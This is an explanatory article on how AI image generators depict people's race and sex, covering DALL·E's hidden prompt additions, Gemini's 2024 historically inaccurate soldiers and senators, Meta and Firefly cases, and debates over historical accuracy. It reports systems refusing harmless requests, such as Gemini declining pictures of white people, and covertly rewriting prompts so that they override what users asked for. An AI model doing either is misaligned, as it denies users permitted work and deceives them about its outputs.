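# Historical accuracy and demographic representation in AI-generated images and stories

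## How a short request becomes a picture of a particular person

Text-to-image systems are AI programs that draw a picture from a written description. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) cites a figure of more than 34 million AI-generated pictures a day by December 2023. A description can be as short as "a firefighter". It can also concern the past, as when a teacher illustrating a lesson types "a German soldier in 1943". Neither request gives the person's age, sex or skin colour.

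A sentence can leave out a person's skin colour, age and gender. "The firefighter climbed the ladder" is complete, and a reader could finish a whole novel without learning the firefighter's skin colour. But unless smoke or a mask hides the face, a picture of the same scene shows skin of some colour and a person of roughly some age, and most viewers will take the figure for a man or a woman. A request that leaves open something the output must settle is called an underspecified prompt.

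The two examples differ in how many different people the picture could plausibly show. Firefighters today include men and women of every race, so almost any adult would be plausible. The German army of 1943 had a specific demographic make-up, so the range of plausible faces is far narrower.

### The steps between the words and the picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public description of the system's risks and safeguards, explains the process in unusual detail. The user's message went to GPT-4, the language model inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, while filters checked it for banned content. If the request was vague, GPT-4 wrote a more detailed one and sent it to DALL·E 3, the image model. Classifiers then screened the finished picture and could block it before the user saw it. The classifiers OpenAI described checked for things like sexual content and public figures, but none compared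 the people in a picture with the period it was supposed to show.

In the middle step, called prompt rewriting, software automatically alters or expands the request. In DALL·E 3, this step added detail to make pictures more interesting, removed the names of public figures and brands, and could add descriptions of people the user had mentioned but not described.

Baum and Villasenor read the rewritten text in tests they ran in March and April 2024. "Generate a banana" became a short paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. "A group of rich people" became a "diverse group" in evening dress outside a mansion, and slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some range of skin tones. When they typed only "rich people", the rewritten text didn't mention diversity and the pictures showed little of it, so the words "a group of" seem to have triggered the instruction.

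Their most useful test used the prompt "a successful person". All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, yet none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The rewriting had added a suit and an office tower, but the person's apparent ethnicity, gender and age came from the image model. These traits can therefore be set either when the prompt is rewritten or when the image is generated, and fixing one step does not fix the other.

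Rewriting a request can also hide what an image model is able to draw. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) covers a study of 4,800 images in which DALL·E 3 drew dairy farms as green pasture 94% of the time, even when asked to show what most farms look like. Fewer than 3% of lactating cows in the United States live mainly on pasture. The same model could draw barns and concrete pens when the rewriting step was blocked. Dairy farms have nothing to do with race or sex, so this example shows that the added text can make pictures less accurate even when no diversity policy is involved.

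There is one more stage between the text and the picture. An image model works from a text embedding, a long list of numbers that encodes the prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, write the process as two equations:

e = f(u; s)
x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's request and s is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see. The function f turns both into the embedding e. The image generator g then turns e, plus some random noise ε, into the picture x. Because of the noise, the same request gives a different picture each time, so one picture of a white male firefighter proves very little and researchers generate many.

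Park and colleagues tested eight recent models with 1,024 prompts, generating ten pictures per prompt. Four of the models use a language model to interpret the request, and the other four use an older, simpler encoder. At every level of prompt detail, the language-model group produced sets of people further from an even split between categories, though whether an even split is the right standard is disputed. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the embeddings of plain job titles had weaker associations with gender. They also decoded embeddings back into words and found gendered terms that no user had typed. The decoded text and the final picture agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50% for an attribute with two values, so this is evidence of a link, but it does not prove that the text stage mostly determines those attributes.

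### Where the defaults come from

A model's demographic default is the mix of races, sexes and ages it produces when the request names none. It comes mostly from the training data. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and a model of this kind is trained to match the distribution of its data. If most pictures with "firefighter" in the caption show white men, most of the firefighters it draws will be white men. Similarly, its pictures of "1943" are based on whatever images people have captioned that way, which presumably include film stills and video-game art as well as photographs.

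Filtering training data can make a model's defaults more skewed. OpenAI wanted to keep violent and sexual images out of its training set, and to check the effect it trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy drew more men than women, while the second drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI guessed that the filter had removed more images of women, either because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often or because the filter itself was biased. Consistent with this, filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

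The repair was to make some of the surviving images count for more. OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether a given image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and weighted each image by the ratio of the two probabilities:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if the training set held four copies of it. With these weights, the change in frequency for both words shrank to about 1%. But this only undid the harm from the filter. The full data already leaned towards male chief executives, and OpenAI left that problem for later.

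Defaults also depend on what people ask for. OpenAI found that the people in early users' DALL·E 3 images were mostly white, young and female, but in later tests with prompts such as "a doctor", the released model drew mostly men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that racial variety had not improved across several generations of models.

A diversity intervention is any added instruction, training or adjustment meant to widen the range of people shown. Developers can intervene in the training data, as above, in the tuning that follows the main training run, or in the image model's internal representation of a request. *FairImagen* (2025) offers a post-processing method, and other researchers have fine-tuned image models for fairness or edited individual concepts inside them.

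Prompt rewriting is the easiest step to change, because a developer can edit a written instruction in an afternoon without changing the image model, but the gains can be small. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI scored several set-ups on an internal scale of how well the rewritten prompts matched what it wanted. Tuning the instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0, while adding a second rewriting pass by another language model raised it as far as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version for reasons of speed and user experience. Park and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the language model writes new instructions for each request and varies only what the user left open, so that "a female data engineer" stays female. This reduced the skew and required between 5% and 23% more computation.

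### DALL·E 2 in July 2022

The first diversity intervention to become widely known was a simple form of prompt rewriting. OpenAI had been previewing DALL·E 2 to a limited number of people since April 2022, and some of them had flagged biased pictures. On 18 July, according to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022), the company announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example. It did not explain what the technique was.

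The only number in the announcement was that, after the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also measures what users said they saw, not whether the pictures were accurate. A batch of pictures showing people from five continents would score very well whether it showed them as firefighters or as German soldiers.

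Users worked out the method within hours. Andy Baio, a Twitter user, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and posted the results the same day. If the system was quietly adding words to the end of requests, the image model would put those words on the sign. The pictures showed people with signs that spelled "woman", "black", "Asian", "female" and "Africa". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. When he asked for a person holding a sign that says, and ended the prompt there, he got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". Another test produced a pixel-art stick figure captioned "BLACK MALE".

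This was still an inference from outputs, and image models sometimes produce odd results. But Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text is rare in generated pictures unless the prompt contains it, and words for race and sex were unlikely to keep appearing by chance. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. If a request described a generic person, the system told DALL·E 2 to add a race and a gender, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

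Offert and Phan complained that OpenAI had added words to users' prompts and left the model as it was. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the update a sticking plaster. These criticisms describe the mechanism correctly, since the old default would return as soon as the extra words were gone. They are weaker if the concern is the pictures people received, which Offert and Phan grant showed a more even spread of gender and race after 18 July. Better pictures don't answer the separate complaint that users had to discover the change by a trick.

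The rule itself is a problem for requests about the past. "A German soldier in 1943" describes a generic person without specifying race or gender, so the rule covers it just as it covers "a firefighter". OpenAI mentioned no exception for history. Applied literally and weighted by the world's population, the rule would have made about half of the soldiers women.

DALL·E 3 replaced the added keywords with a full rewrite of the request by GPT-4. OpenAI reported that early versions sometimes added people nobody had asked for. A picture of a kingdom of potatoes, for example, included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. In another test, the word "Japanese" in a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as his face. The second result matters more for historical scenes, because a word added to vary the people can also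 change the setting.

### Image generation inside a chat model

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier generator, DALL·E, was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step into a picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model produces text. The practical gain, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), is that the model can draw on the earlier conversation and on what it has learned from text. If a user has spent ten minutes asking about the Eastern Front and then asks for "a soldier", the generator can use that conversation when it produces the image.

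OpenAI also said it wanted the details the model adds to a user's request to reflect the relevant context, including "a relevant range of possibilities rather than defaulting exclusively to the most common demographics". This guidance is fairly clear for a firefighter, but for the soldier it depends entirely on what counts as "relevant".

Later systems can also do research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web before it draws, so in principle it could look up who served in a given army. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* noted that OpenAI declined to disclose the underlying model's architecture, so how that model works is less clear.

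Some image generators still rewrite prompts. OpenAI tells developers that the main chat model will automatically revise their image prompts, and it returns the revised text in a separate field. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool, which is on by default for several Imagen models and returns the new text only if the original prompt was under 30 words. Neither the 2.0 card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, has a section on demographic bias, although the 2023 and 2025 cards both did. Outsiders therefore have less official information about how OpenAI's current models depict a person the prompt doesn't describe than they had about DALL·E 3.

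### Two aims and four views

A developer who has to decide how a system depicts people from the past when a request doesn't describe them has two aims that can conflict. One is to show the past as it was, which includes demographic factuality, or how closely the people in a picture match the racial or sex make-up of the real historical group. The other is to avoid showing the same kinds of people every time. A developer can vary the people shown for "a firefighter" with little loss of accuracy, but the aims conflict for "a German soldier in 1943", as Google found in early 2024 when its Gemini system drew racially diverse soldiers for that army.

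There are four main views on what should decide such cases:

- The historical record should decide, so the people in the picture should look like the people who were there.
- A scene from the past may be cast as a director casts a play, with actors whom the record would not have supplied.
- Changing the faces alone serves neither goal, because it misstates who was present and still leaves the rest of the story as it was.
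- The user's request should decide, and the system's task is to work out what the user wants the picture for.

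## Documented failures, from Gemini's 1943 soldiers to the present

People on all four sides cite the same few incidents. The best known began on 1 February 2024, when Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024) announced image generation for Bard, the company's chatbot, which Google soon renamed Gemini. The pictures came from Imagen 2, Google's image model at the time.

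### Gemini in February 2024

The first complaints to spread widely were about pictures of people in the present. A former Google engineer posted results for requests such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", which showed mostly women of colour, and wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge white people. By the morning of 21 February, according to The Daily Dot's *Why Google's new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024), other users on X had moved on to historical subjects, asking for Vikings, popes, physicists, people born in Scotland in the 1800s and the US Founding Fathers, and sharing the racially mixed results. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) lists a woman as pope and a dark-skinned German soldier among the pictures that went viral. Many of those posting were right-wing,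 and some presented the results as part of a conspiracy against white people. A US executive order of July 2025 cited pictures from this episode.

A screenshot doesn't prove what the user typed, and AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* could not verify the prompts behind the viral images. The most useful check is Robertson's *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, published in The Verge on 21 February. A colleague typed "a German soldier from 1943" into the mobile app and got illustrations of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. This confirmed that Gemini did draw such soldiers, although the desktop version refused to. Robertson's own request for "a US senator from the 1800s" gave even less accurate results, showing what appeared to be three women of colour and an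 Asian American man. The first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922.

The images of the Founding Fathers were harder to reproduce. Robertson got group shots of almost exclusively white men, and The Daily Dot got several white men with one man of colour. Google may already have been adjusting the system by then, or the earlier users may have posted only the most striking of many attempts. Some accounts also overstate what happened. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* describes a chatbot that draws German soldiers, none of them white, but the set in The Verge included a white man.

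Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people. In repeated tests for Fox Business' *Google to pause Gemini image generation*, it refused to show a picture of a white person on the ground that doing so would reinforce stereotypes. When asked for a picture of a Black person, it offered pictures celebrating Black achievement. These showed Maya Angelou, Barack Obama and other famous people, so the test may have measured what Gemini could look up more than what it would draw. DIGIT reproduces a closer comparison by an X user, in which Gemini drew four versions of a Black couple as king and queen, then refused to draw a white couple in the same roles.

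Other testers got different results. When The Daily Dot asked for a white person and then for a Black person, Gemini refused both. It also included a white man when asked for "an American". Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* reports that the magazine could not replicate some users' claims, but the only test it describes took place on 22 February, when Gemini was already refusing every image request. Measuring how lopsided the refusals were would have taken many paired requests, and nobody seems to have published such a test before Google switched the feature off.

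### Google's explanation and what outsiders inferred

Google's first statement, on 21 February, admitted inaccuracies in some historical pictures but defended the general policy of showing a wide range of people, because people around the world use Gemini. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote in a post that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical ones (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The next morning, the company paused the generation of all pictures of people.

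The fullest account came on 23 February from Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

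The first cause would account for the soldiers and senators, and the second for the refusals. Raghavan also wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical images or to refuse to depict any particular group.

This explanation lacks detail, and AP called it partial. Raghavan didn't identify any of the pictures that had caused the trouble or any of the prompts that Gemini had wrongly refused. He wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean that it trained the model further or changed the model's written instructions. He also didn't explain why a model would become more cautious "over time" in a product that was three weeks old.

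Outsiders offered prompt rewriting as the missing explanation. Platformer stated as fact that Gemini rewrote requests to make the pictures more diverse, as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 already did. Raghavan's post doesn't mention rewriting, but Gemini's replies support the inference. Robertson had typed nothing about diversity, yet Gemini introduced the results as "diverse US senators from the 1800s". The Daily Dot asked for the Founding Fathers, and Gemini offered to depict "a diverse group of individuals" from the American Revolution. Because the word "diverse" appeared in the chatbot's text in both cases, the language model had probably added it before or while the request went to the image model. Platformer also attributed the refusals to rewriting, but the evidence for that is weaker because Google gave a separate cause for them.

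People also disagreed about motive. Elon Musk, who owns X and has his own AI company, called Gemini's programming racist and "anti-civilizational". Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, blamed a left-wing company culture. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. None of them offered internal evidence. The public record shows that Google deliberately widened the range of people shown and failed to exempt historical images, but not that anyone at Google wanted images of Black German soldiers.

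On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's text and image responses had offended users and shown "bias", a word Raghavan had not used. He promised new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing. Baum and Villasenor quote Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, as conceding that "we definitely messed up on the image generation".

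Pichai wanted the service fixed within weeks, but pictures of people took about six months to return for some users and about a year for most free users. On 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access in English for paying subscribers, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *Release notes* list the feature for Gemini Advanced subscribers on 9 October and for some business customers on 21 October. In February 2025, 9to5Google reported a target of 1 March for the rest of the Gemini app, and Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found the feature working on some free accounts that month.

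The relaunched version would not generate images of children or photorealistic images of identifiable people. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It published no figures with the announcement, so readers could not tell how often a request for a 1943 German soldier would now go wrong.

### Meta's Imagine and Adobe Firefly

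Within weeks, reporters had found similar pictures from two other companies. On 1 March, a week after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) described pictures from Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages. A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms.

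The pictures of the colonial group and the football players are odd if the aim was variety, because everyone in each picture was of the same sex and, in the colonial one, apparently of the same race. The system may have added a single description to each request, which the image model then applied to everyone in the scene. This is a guess, since Meta did not immediately reply to Axios and, unlike Google, never explained the cause. Imagine also blocked certain words in Instagram, including "Nazi" and "slave". The block would have prevented pictures like Gemini's soldiers, at least for users who typed "Nazi", but it would also have stopped a teacher from illustrating a lesson on American slavery.

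Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tested Adobe's image generator, Firefly, with prompts like those that had led to criticism of Gemini. Firefly drew Black soldiers for "German soldiers in 1945", Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. Asked for a comic-book character of an old white man, it returned one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Adobe replied that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events, and that these pictures were "inadvertently off base".

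Albergotti took the Adobe results as evidence that the fault lay in the technology, because Adobe's culture and training data (stock and openly licensed pictures) differ from Google's. The comparison does weaken the claim that the problem was peculiar to Google, but both companies had deliberately intervened. Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* reports that early Firefly models reinforced stereotypes for prompts like "CEO" and "doctor", and that the company responded by analysing more than 200,000 images and prompts and changing its training sets and their labels. The models had trouble distinguishing prompts for Vikings from prompts for doctors, but the developers had chosen to widen the range of people shown.

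Complaints about Firefly are also older than the Gemini affair. Albergotti found one from May 2023 by a customer who wanted an elderly white man for a comic and kept getting one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white version. The complaints continued through 2025. In September of that year, abpositive (2025) wrote in *STOP FORCING DIVERSITY INTO RESULTS*, a post on Adobe's user forum, that three out of four results showed people of colour when they requested only white people for historical and sociological illustrations. An experienced user replied that the same thing had happened to them, and suggested naming the ethnicity early in the prompt, adding physical details and ending with "no other ethnicities".

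A week later, another Firefly user got signs much like those that had exposed DALL·E 2's hidden keywords in 2022. In *Why would it add things about race?*, dennis_2510 (2025) described asking for a notice telling employees to wash their hands and getting signs with words such as "Asian", "latinx" and "Light skinned" on them. Another forum member repeated the test, got signs mentioning light and dark skin tones, and guessed that Firefly was adding diversity terms to the prompt and confusing them with the text for the sign. A third thought the words came from the training pictures. Hidden additions seem the likelier explanation, because hand-washing notices rarely mention skin tone, but nobody in the thread spoke for Adobe.

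In November 2025, a user replying to the thread *Feedback on Adobe Firefly Image Generation Quality* (Nue Leaf Creative, 2025) complained that pictures for events in Japan and the Black Forest showed Black and Hispanic people. The user added that everyone in a single picture tended to have the same ethnicity, which resembles what Axios saw in Meta's tool.

Forum posts are weak evidence of how often something happens, because satisfied users have no reason to write one. Some complaints about prompt rewriting come with better evidence. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer who asked DALL·E 3 in January 2024 for a picture of a child named Kate cooking with friends. OpenAI's system returned the picture along with its rewritten prompt, which labelled the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern.

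### Failures in the opposite direction

A month after Axios had found Imagine mixing the races of the Founding Fathers, CNN found that the same tool could barely mix the races of a married couple. Thorbecke, in *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, followed up a report by The Verge with a series of requests that named both people's race:

| Request | What Imagine drew |
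|---|---|
| An Asian man with a white wife | An East Asian man and an East Asian woman |
| A Black woman with a white husband | Black couples |
| An Asian woman and her Caucasian friend | Two Asian women |
| A Black woman and her Asian friend | Two Black women |
| A Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | A Black man in a yarmulke and an Asian woman |
| An interracial couple | Nothing: the tool refused |

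The one success on the list, and a few others after many attempts, show that the model could draw such a couple but rarely did. Such couples are common in the United States, where about 19% of married opposite-sex couples were interracial in 2022, according to US Census data cited by CNN.

In early 2025 Milwaukee Independent, a local news site, tried to use OpenAI's DALL·E to illustrate Ezekiel Gillespie, a Black man whose lawsuit secured the vote for Black men in Wisconsin in 1866. Across 48 pictures, despite detailed descriptions and repeated corrections, the model drew him as white or as someone whose race was unclear. After many more failures, the staff got pictures of Black men, mostly by adding science-fiction elements to the prompt. That suggests the model had difficulty combining a Black man with a nineteenth-century setting. About a month later the site tried again with GPT-4o's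 built-in image generator, which solved many of these problems but introduced a few new ones. Unlike in the Gemini case, historical accuracy here required showing a Black man.

In other failures, the prompt leaves open who should appear, but the model returns a narrow range of people. In July 2025, *firefly is incredibly biased to stereotypes* (sedesign, 2025) reported that Firefly had returned only men in power stances for "business work team" and mainly smiling Black women for "non-traditional work team". Other users were accusing Firefly of forced diversity at the time.

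In December 2025 the Guardian reported on Nano Banana Pro, an image model that Google had released the month before. Asked dozens of times for a volunteer helping children in Africa, it almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Aid workers and scholars call pictures of a white outsider bringing help to waiting Africans "white saviour" imagery. The request didn't specify the volunteer's race, and many volunteers in Africa are African. Less than two years after Gemini's soldiers, another Google model was producing the sort of stereotype that Google had tried to prevent with its tuning in 2024.

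### Cases from 2026

Few cases from 2026 are documented, and none is a clear repeat of the 1943 soldiers. Popular AI's roundup of complaints, published in November 2026, has nothing newer than the Firefly post of September 2025.

The nearest recent match is another report from one Firefly user. defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz (2026), in *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*, asked in April for pictures suited to Canada and found that nine people in ten were Asian. When the user asked for no Asian people, everyone was Asian. A reply blamed the wording, saying that naming a thing to exclude it can make an image model draw it. The same user had earlier failed to remove a walrus from a logo, so the second result at least may have little to do with any policy on race.

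Two better-publicised stories concern other problems. In September, IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased'* (2026) covered a student's complaint that an apparent AI edit had changed his race and gender in a photograph advertising the university's dining service. That complaint concerns a picture of a real, living person. In July, Asmelash and Brown (2026), in *Trump's Freedom 250 gives the founders an AI glow-up*, wrote about AI portraits that misrepresented the American founders' looks, though not their race, by making them more attractive.

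The shortage of cases could mean that newer systems handle history better, that journalists lost interest, or that users learned to write longer prompts. Counting news stories can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Four kinds of failure

These incidents often appear together under the heading of "AI bias", but they involve four different errors.

| Kind of failure | Cases set in the past | Cases set in the present |
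|---|---|---|
| Overriding a stated attribute | Gillespie drawn as white; people of colour in Firefly illustrations of white historical groups | Meta's couples and friends; Firefly's "old white man" |
| A range where history gives none | Gemini's soldiers and senators; Meta's popes and founders; Firefly's Vikings | None by definition, though Meta's women football players are close |
| A stereotype where a range exists | None among these reports | Nano Banana Pro's volunteer; Firefly's all-male business team |
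| Refusal | Gemini on Vikings and on US presidents of the 1800s; Meta on "slave" | Gemini on white people; Meta on "interracial couple" |

The false range is the only one of these failures that depends on history, because recognising it requires knowing who served in the German army or sat in the Senate. When a system overrides a stated attribute, the mistake is clear from the user's own words, whether the scene is set in 1866 or today. A refusal can block a historical subject, but it produces no picture that could mislead anyone about the past. Stereotypes could also appear in historical scenes, for example if a model drew every medieval farm worker as a man, but the reported cases are all modern.

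Overriding and refusal are also easier to judge, because hardly anyone defends a system that shows a Black husband when the user asked for a white one. False ranges and stereotypes are harder to judge, because both arise when the user hasn't said what the people should look like. An instruction to vary the people shown would have improved Nano Banana Pro's images of volunteers, but a similar instruction probably produced Gemini's soldiers.

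## The view that the historical record should decide

People who hold this view think Gemini's mixed-race German soldiers were wrong because the German army of 1943 did not look like that. They argue that when a request names a real group from the past, the system should draw the people who belonged to it, regardless of how the developer would like the group to have looked or who will see the picture today.

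Supporters of this view point out that most people get their idea of a Roman legionary or a medieval pope from textbook illustrations, films and television rather than from historical records. A generated picture on a teacher's slide becomes another such source. How much audiences absorb from fiction is an empirical question, but pupils who know little about a period can't easily correct a false picture of it.

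Some errors also do more damage than others. The Nazi state classified people by race, and in 1937 its doctors sterilised several hundred Black German children. A picture of a Black man in Nazi uniform shows a member of a persecuted group as one of the regime's soldiers. Someone who saw only the picture would conclude that the regime accepted soldiers of any race.

The same applies to Gemini's images of nineteenth-century US senators, which included women of colour. Only two Black men and no women served in the Senate between 1800 and 1900. Showing women of colour as senators in that period hides the exclusion that people at the time practised and suffered, and makes it harder to understand why women had to campaign for the vote.

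This second argument appeals to people who disagree about most other things. Many of the loudest complaints about Gemini came from the right, but a historian of slavery has as much reason to object to an image of a racially mixed constitutional convention. Following the historical record doesn't always favour white faces. It would have required DALL·E to draw Ezekiel Gillespie, the Wisconsin voting-rights plaintiff, as a Black man.

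### Manzoni, Mantel and the limits of invention

Novelists argued about this rule long before image models existed. Alessandro Manzoni wrote *The Betrothed*, the most famous Italian historical novel, but later concluded in his essay *On the Historical Novel* (1850) that the form could not work. He argued that marking the invented parts breaks the story into two kinds of writing that the reader has to believe in different ways, but if they are left unmarked, the reader can't tell fact from invention and ends up misinformed.

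A novelist can explain in an author's note which details are documented and which are invented, but nothing inside a generated picture can show that the helmet is based on a museum piece and the face is a guess.

Hilary Mantel, the English novelist who twice won the Booker Prize for her books about Thomas Cromwell, was less pessimistic. In *Can these bones live?*, the text of her fourth Reith Lecture for BBC radio, Mantel (2017) advised other writers: "don't lie. Don't go against known facts." She accepted that they may select, highlight and leave things out. Where the evidence fails, a novelist may have to guess, and Mantel considered the guess valid if the novelist understands the context. She had followed her own rule even though it constrained her plots. In her novel about the French Revolution, the three heroes are absent from the fall of the Bastille because the real men were not there.

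Her best argument for the rule concerns *The Tudors*, a television series that merged Henry VIII's two sisters into one. The writers married this composite sister to an invented king of Portugal, whom she soon murdered. But the real Margaret married the king of Scotland, so in the series James V, who is mentioned, has no mother, and Mary, Queen of Scots, and Lady Jane Grey could never have existed. Changing one fact makes others impossible. A Black woman in the Senate of 1850 similarly implies a country with neither slavery nor a male-only franchise.

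Mantel was talking about plots and family trees, but her rule extends fairly well to the faces in a picture. For "a German soldier in 1943", the known facts determine the soldier's sex and narrow the likely race, but leave age, build, hair and expression open. For "farm workers in twelfth-century Norfolk", nobody knows what any particular person looked like, but the context still rules out most of the world's faces and clearly allows women. A developer could widen the range of people in both pictures without contradicting anything known.

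Some historians want a firmer line between fact and fiction. The Tudor historian John Guy worried about novels that blur the two. Michael Durrant, in Bangor University's *'Facts are not truth'*, took the worry seriously, but replied that novelists sometimes invent things to sharpen readers' ability to tell fact from fiction. That reply depends on readers knowing that they are reading a novel, whereas a picture that a pupil finds in a slide deck may not be labelled as fiction.

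People who work on historical films and games also distinguish accuracy from authenticity, the sense that a work is true to its period. Mantel gives an example of a fake that felt more authentic than the original. Early in the eighteenth century, restorers at Windsor Castle decided that the fifteenth-century kitchen roof didn't look medieval enough, so they added hollow pine arches painted to look like old oak. In 2013 Andrew Salvati and Jonathan Bullinger used the term "selective authenticity" for something similar in games about the Second World War, which combine careful period detail with the conventions of war films.

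Image models learn partly from film stills and game art, so they may well reproduce what feels right rather than what is accurate. Following the historical record is therefore a different rule from leaving the model alone, and any claim about how accurate untouched models are needs its own evidence. Accurate faces also don't guarantee a true picture of the past. Gresham College's *Historical Fiction from Sir Walter Scott to Georgette Heyer and Hilary Mantel* quotes the novelist Henry James, who thought a writer could gather endless facts from documents and relics and still fail to represent how people in the past saw the world.

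### The BBC's review of how it portrays people

The argument about hidden exclusion appeared in a mainstream source in January 2026, in a review of how BBC programmes portray different communities. Anne Morrison, a former chair of Bafta, and the media consultant Chris Banatvala carried out the review for the BBC's board. One subject was colour-blind casting, which means choosing actors without regard to race and asking the audience to disregard it too.

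Morrison and Banatvala cited the casting of Nathaniel Curtis, an actor of colour, as Isaac Newton in *Doctor Who*, according to The Independent's *BBC warned against 'tick-box' diversity and 'preachy' storylines in review*. They warned that dramas in which people of colour rise to become scientists, courtiers and lords may have the unintended effect of "erasing the past exclusion and oppression of ethnic minorities". Viewers could then become complacent about the opportunities people of colour used to have. They also found that interviewees of colour were as emphatic as white ones that diversity should not look forced.

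But the reviewers did not call for an end to colour-blind casting. They asked producers to consider their choices carefully, and noted that without it the roles open to actors of colour would be "severely restricted". The Spectator Australia's *Stop shoehorning diversity into BBC dramas* (2026) treated the review, which included a survey of 4,500 adults, as an admission of guilt, and complained of productions that distort history "deliberately and cynically". The claim that the distortion is deliberate goes further than the reviewers did, since they described an unintended side effect.

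The reviewers' main reason for tolerating colour-blind casting doesn't apply to image generators, since no actor loses a part when a model draws Newton as white. On this point, the case for following the record is stronger for generated pictures than for television. Their warning about complacency is weaker evidence, because it describes something that "may" happen and the reported passages include no measurement of it.

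### Executive Order 14319

The view became US government policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order covers only what federal agencies buy. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

The order opens with three examples. In the first, a leading model drew popes, Vikings and the American founders with the wrong race or sex, which the order blames on its makers training it to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. In the second, a model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. In the third, which involved text, a chatbot responded that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't name Google, but the first two examples match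 complaints about Gemini. Google had explained the historical pictures differently, as a failure to make exceptions.

Agencies may buy only large language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. They must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
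- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

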